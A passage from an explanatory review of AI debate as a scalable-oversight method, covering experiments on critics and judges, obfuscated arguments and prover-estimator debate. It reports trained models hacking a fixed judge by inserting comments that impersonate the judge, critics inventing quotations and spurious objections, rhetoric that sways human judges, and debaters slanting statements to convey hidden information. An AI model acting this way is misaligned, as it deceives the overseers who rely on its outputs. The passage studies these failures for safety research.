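Elasky and colleagues explain the split by two conditions. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Because both conditions failed in the same pairs, the experiment cannot show whether either one would be enough. Five pairs are also too few to establish a rule. In a June update that added mathematics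 problems, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes the requirement more simply, as a judge above a certain level of capability.

The first condition should be easy to meet for Bowman's purpose, because a model that scores 95% on graduate-level science will usually be a better critic than a person from another field. The second condition is harder to meet, because a judge can check a claim about code by working through an example, but a non-expert may have no way to check a claim about organic chemistry.

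Rebuttals again made no measurable difference. Verdicts after the critic's opening statement matched those after the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. Elasky and colleagues note that rebuttals could still be useful in training, which they did not study.

### Training against a judge that does not learn

The second study, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), did train its models. It examined reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge supplies the rewards. A model trained this way can learn to exploit the judge's errors instead of getting better at the task. This form of reward hacking is also called judge hacking.

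Researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training and solved only 66.7% of the test problems on its own. One copy of the trained model, Alice, wrote a solution, and another, Bob, criticised it. The judge then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. If six of the votes were for "correct", Alice received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. The baseline left out Bob.

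Without a critic, Alice's rewards kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. Alice learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an approving critic, and about 90% of solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. With a critic, this behaviour did not appear, the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as before, and accuracy remained near its peak.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on unseen problems |
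|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.63% |
| Judge, after a debate | 74.74% |
| The correct answers | 77.30% |

Training on the correct answers, which gives a rough upper limit, beat the baseline by 4.67 points. Debate beat it by 2.11 points, recovering about 45% of that gap. The two-point improvement is small and comes from only three baseline runs and four debate runs. The stability matters more, because developers cannot tell when accuracy has peaked if nobody knows the right answers, so they need a method that does not get worse if they train for too long.

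The benefit depended on keeping Bob's criticisms short. In early runs with no word limit, Bob wrote increasingly long critiques and won almost every debate because the judge was biased towards long answers. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training leads to judge hacking by default unless developers restrict the players, but they acknowledge that a short limit can also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error.

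This result is strong evidence against unrestricted debate with a fixed judge. It is weaker evidence against Bowman and Lanham's full plan, which uses unstructured debates but also trains the judge, because a judge in training might have stopped rewarding length. However, they would also need a fixed judge for questions where nobody knows the correct answers, and hacking would be hardest to notice there.

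Early trials that allowed draws did no better than the baseline, which is mildly discouraging for Bowman's idea of letting debates end undecided. Instructions to be honest also had little lasting effect. The standard prompt told Bob to confirm correct solutions, and at first Bob often did, but by late in training it rarely conceded because conceding earned nothing.

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words. Bob began inventing quotations and falsely claiming that Alice had misread the problem, and the judge often believed Bob. Giving Alice a rebuttal made the verdicts more reliable and raised accuracy almost to the level with the normal judge. So rebuttals can matter in training, even though they had no measurable effect on finished models in Elasky and colleagues' experiment.

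A 2026 training experiment by Wells and colleagues had a similar set-up, according to Kenton and colleagues, but used easier problems, most of which the model could already solve before training. The proposer's accuracy rose, as in the DeepMind study, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections and judge hacking got worse. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference in results partly to the easy problems, which led Wells and colleagues to weaken their model by limiting how long it could reason.

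Both experiments produced better solutions, which is what a developer wants from training. But Bowman also wanted to be able to rely on the judge's verdict when nobody can check the answer. A critic that persuades the judge to reject correct answers makes that verdict unreliable, even if the proposer has improved.

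## The doubts: long arguments, fallible judges and unfamiliar subjects

Bowman ended the talk with reasons debate might fail even with very good debaters. Some right answers may have no argument short enough for a person to follow. Judges may have blind spots that training cannot remove, and they may do much worse on the unfamiliar subjects he intended the method for. Audience members pressed him on the blind spots and asked what happens when both debaters are wrong.

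### Arguments too long to follow

Bowman told the workshop that "we're stuck" if the simplest argument for the right answer is too complex for any human judge. This would happen, for example, if the proof required checking an exponential number of cases. Irving and colleagues designed their 2018 proposal for such questions, and a small version of its prime-counting debate shows how it works. There are six primes below 16, but Alice claims there are seven. In each round, Alice counts the primes in each half of the disputed range, and Bob disputes one of the counts.

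| Round | Disputed claim | Alice's count, lower half | Alice's count, upper half | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 primes in 0–15 | 4 in 0–7 | 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
| 2 | 3 primes in 8–15 | 1 in 8–11 | 2 in 12–15 | 12–15 |
| 3 | 2 primes in 12–15 | 1 in 12–13 | 1 in 14–15 | 14–15 |
| 4 | 1 prime in 14–15 | 0 at 14 | 1 at 15 | 15 |

The judge checks that each pair of counts adds up to the disputed total, then checks whether 15 is prime. Bob would have had a false count to dispute wherever Alice had hidden the extra prime. Each round halves the range, so 30 rounds are enough for 2^30 numbers, or about 1.07 billion. The judge still has to test only one number for primality, whereas testing all of them at one per second would take 34 years.

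The weak point is that Bob has to know which half is wrong in every round. The 2018 proof assumes he does because it assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Real debaters have limits that a dishonest one can exploit. Barnes and Christiano called this the problem of obfuscated arguments in *Debate update*, a December 2020 follow-up to the OpenAI trials. Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. A quick test proves the number is not prime but doesn't reveal its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater says it is prime, divides the possible values of the smaller factor into two ranges, and claims that neither range contains a factor. Both debaters know one of these claims is false. But the honest debater can't reliably say which one, round after round, because that would mean factoring the number,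 which is far too hard.

Dishonest debaters can do something similar without cryptography. To defend a false claim F, they pick a related statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, then claim both "A" and "if A, then F". The second claim is false if A is true; otherwise the first is. They can then split each claim in the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, of which only one is false, and a judge who checks 100 at random has about a 10% chance of finding it.

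Barnes and Christiano doubted that the RSA example would fool anyone in practice, because a judge could learn that factoring is much harder than testing for primes. The physics questions in their trials worried them more. As far as they could tell, they could construct an obfuscated argument for every question, and the honest arguments looked much the same. Two honest arguments had reached around 30 steps with less than half of the reasoning laid out. Whether the argument is honest or obfuscated, the judge sees a long argument, a debater who says it is probably sound, and another who says there is probably a mistake somewhere but cannot find it. Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust only arguments that are small enough to search for flaws or robust enough to survive a few.

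According to *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Bowman and Lanham allowed undecided debates partly to reduce the problem of obfuscated arguments. A judge who refuses to rule on arguments that nobody can fully check won't accept an obfuscated one. But that judge also won't accept honest arguments that are just as long, so Bowman's first doubt remains.

Nobody knows how often obfuscation would arise in practice. Debates about QuALITY stories are unlikely to reveal it, since a few quotations usually settle them. The 2018 paper's lead author, Geoffrey Irving, wrote in 2025 that experiments since that paper had been too weak to detect the problem.

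### Estimating where the flaw might be

Two weeks before the talk, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) showed that an honest debater with realistic computing power can win under different rules. The judge still checks only a small part of the argument, but the debaters must write out all of it. For a large piece of software, this would mean documenting how and why every part works.

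Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, tried to avoid that cost. Their debate works as follows:

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question and breaks the argument into a few subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each subclaim is true.
3. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right.
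4. Alice breaks that subclaim down further, and they repeat the process until the judge can decide the remaining claim directly.

In each round, Alice earns a reward if Bob's new probabilities conflict with his previous probability in the direction Alice predicted. In the last round, the judge's answer replaces Bob's new probabilities.

Bob therefore no longer has to find the flaw. Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob can rate each one 90% likely. Alice will probably pick a true one, in which case Bob is off by only ten percentage points. If Alice hides the flaw among ten more subclaims in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point. Rewards are proportional to Bob's error, so Alice gains very little from obfuscation.

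The same tactic can defeat an honest Alice. In a proof with 1,000 steps, Bob can rate every step 99.9% likely and still insist that the conclusion is false, because one wrong step is enough to break the proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be stable. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must satisfy

probability that the conclusion is wrong ≤ ρ × ε,

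where a small ρ means a robust argument. For example, suppose that 8 of 12 studies find that a drug works. Someone would have to overturn two of those eight, or a quarter, before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4. For the 1,000-step proof, ρ is 1,000.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two things about a debate with d levels of subclaims. An honest Alice with a stable argument can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does. Against any strategy of Alice's, there is also a Bob with only moderately more computing power who limits Alice's average payoff to roughly

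(share of questions Alice answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1).

Honesty is therefore the best strategy. If Alice has no stable argument, it may lose even when it is right, so the method rejects some true answers but doesn't reward false ones. Stability also makes training practical. If Bob picked subclaims at random from ten at each of five levels, training might need 10^5, or 100,000, debates before one exposed a flaw. If ρ is 4, it needs on the order of 4^5, or about 1,000.

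These results depend on the strong assumptions that Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and that Bob knows what Alice knows. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but its procedure for building one requires already knowing the right answers, so nobody can run it. Whether ordinary training would find such a Bob is an open question. The guarantee also concerns average rewards over many questions. It gives developers a reason to expect honest debaters after training, but Bowman wanted to be able to trust the verdict on a particular question.

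An early version of the main theorem contained an error, which three of the co-authors found and fixed by changing the definition of stability. Beth Barnes raised a more basic objection in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a summary of the work. She was impressed by the mathematics but thought that the protocol did not solve the original examples, in which the honest argument is long and fragile. This is also a problem for Bowman, because he expected successful debates to come close to proofs, and long proofs are among the least stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest giving the mathematical parts to proof-checking software and debating the rest, which might work for questions that divide neatly in this way.

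### When both debaters are wrong

When Bengio asked what happens if neither debater has the right theory, Bowman answered that the judge must check everything. Irving and colleagues had already considered how a judge could do this in an unfamiliar subject. Someone who has never heard of a "left adjoint" can still see that if left adjoints are unique, and a certain object is a left adjoint, then that object is unique. They admitted that this would leave readers uneasy, and asked whether people are any good at checking statements full of words they don't understand.

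Even a skilled judge will make mistakes over a long argument. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyses a fallible person who checks an AI's argument piece by piece and rejects it as soon as a check fails. More checks make it harder for a false claim to get through, but they also give a true claim more chances to be rejected. If the judge performs each check correctly 99% of the time, the analysis guarantees only a 37% chance that a sound argument survives 100 checks, compared with 90% if the judge is correct 99.9% of the time. Bowman was willing to lose some right answers, but with 99% accuracy per check he might lose most of those that need long arguments.

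Careful checking can expose invented sources and invalid steps, but it does not help much if the sources are genuine, the logic is valid and a premise that everyone accepts is false. That leaves questions where the judge can verify every premise, as in mathematics, some programming and disputes over what a document says. Bowman's example of finding a drug for a new disease is not obviously one of them. A model might pick good molecules because it has learned patterns from thousands of experiments, without any argument that a layperson could check. Barnes and Christiano observed that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of something they could not prove to a layperson with 90% confidence.

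Some evidence suggests that models share mistakes. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) examined 100 cases in which a group of AI models discussed a question and got it wrong. In 65 of them, the models had reinforced each other's false assumptions. Unlike Bowman's debaters, these models were free to agree, and the figure doesn't measure how often such failures happen. But requiring one model to disagree doesn't give it the knowledge to disagree well.

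An opponent's presence can also make the judge less careful, as happened with two of the AI judges that Elasky and colleagues tested. If people react the same way, the opponent would weaken the safeguard Bowman was relying on.

### Blind spots

Another audience member worried that training would teach debaters to exploit human weaknesses. Training pushes the debaters towards a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither debater can do better by changing only its own. One debater always has to defend the wrong answer, so its best strategy may be to hide its mistakes where people are worst at noticing them.

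Bowman replied that the method might need only a small group of heavily trained judges. He also suspected that people can learn to overcome any particular fallacy if someone points it out each time and they lose a few debates because of it. He conceded that if some weaknesses are too deep for that, "then none of this works". He thought such weaknesses would probably undermine science and democracy as well, and Bengio responded, in Bowman's paraphrase, that demagogues succeed.

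The comparison with science is only partly reassuring. Scientists can test a claim by experiment, but a judge may have only the debate to go on, and debaters in training get thousands of chances to learn what fools the judge. Using a small group of judges might make this easier, since the debaters could learn those particular people's mistakes. Irving and colleagues suggested a majority vote among several judges, but neither voting nor prover-estimator debate removes errors that most people share. Irving accepted that if people are systematically biased, even a complete evaluation of the argument could give the wrong answer. One bias that worried him was people's optimism about new safety schemes, because many organisations plan to use methods like debate to oversee AI systems that do safety research.

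Liu and colleagues tested directly whether rhetoric can sway judges. They had language models debate four detective stories, with one side accusing the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. They then rewrote one side's arguments in one of four ways: adding length, using jargon, committing logical fallacies, or anchoring, which means putting favourable information first so that it influences how people read the rest. This produced 68 debates, including four unaltered ones. Each of 369 participants did one practice round with feedback and then judged one debate.

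| Manipulation | Shift towards the manipulated side | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Extra length | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Anchoring | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Jargon | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| All four combined | 8.6 points | 2.9 to 14.2 |

The combined effect is statistically significant, but none of the four is significant by itself. Liu and colleagues also tested each manipulated debate on six AI judges and kept it only if at least one judge moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. The result shows that rhetoric can sway people in debates selected for their power to persuade, but it is weaker evidence about typical debates.

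A more serious problem with applying the result to Bowman's proposal is that Liu and colleagues rewrote only one side's words, so the opponent never had a chance to point out the new fallacy or jargon. Bowman was counting on that kind of correction, repeated over many debates. One practice round also does not test his claim about extensive training.

Participants also did much better when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first (63% right, against 41% when it spoke second). This might be another blind spot, but the speaking order was the same in every version of a story. There were only four stories, and the two in which the truthful side spoke first may have been easier.

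One finding seems to support Bowman. The 88 participants who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. This could mean people resist manipulation once they notice it. But Liu and colleagues asked about bias only after the verdict, and some participants may have called a side biased because they had already decided against it.

The best available evidence on well-trained judges is still the 2023 study by Michael and colleagues. After months of practice, the judges in that study were wrong in 12% of their most confident verdicts. The study did not test whether more training would eliminate the remaining errors, or whether debaters trained against those judges would learn to cause more errors.

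A judge can reach the right verdict and still be misled about something else. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show mathematically that a debater can slant its statements slightly, still win honestly, and use the slant to convey information unrelated to the question. The amount of such information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, which is a disadvantage for a method whose debates are expected to be very long.

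### Judging unfamiliar subjects

Bowman planned to train judges on many subjects with checkable answers, then use them on a subject that is "significantly harder and more alien". He called it a big open question whether their skill would carry over.

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* proposes a way to test whether a judge can handle unfamiliar tasks. Researchers would first train debaters and a judge together on several tasks with known answers, and confirm that the judge improves on new questions from those tasks. They would then stop training the judge, choose a task it has never seen, and train a separate set of debaters on that task through self-play. The researchers would know the answers to the new task but use them only to score the judge. If the method works, the judge should become more accurate as the debaters improve, and eventually become reliable. If its accuracy rises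 and then falls, the debaters have probably learned to exploit it. A test with human judges would be similar, but researchers cannot stop people from learning, so they would have to withhold feedback instead.

No published study appears to include this whole test, although several include parts of it. Arnesen and colleagues trained a judge, froze it and then trained the debaters, but used QuALITY throughout. In the DeepMind experiment on mathematics, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained debaters against a fixed judge, but had not first trained the judge on other subjects. Carro and colleagues tested people on related claims, but they were studying whether beliefs carry over from one debate, not skill at judging.

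GPQA would be a good choice for the unseen task, and success there would be much better evidence than anything available now. But a debater might still argue well in subjects that people can check and deceive only in the others, a possibility that matters most for Bowman's concern about deliberately deceptive systems. The Anthropic update lists a separate test for this, in which researchers assume that the models are already scheming against them and see whether debate still works.
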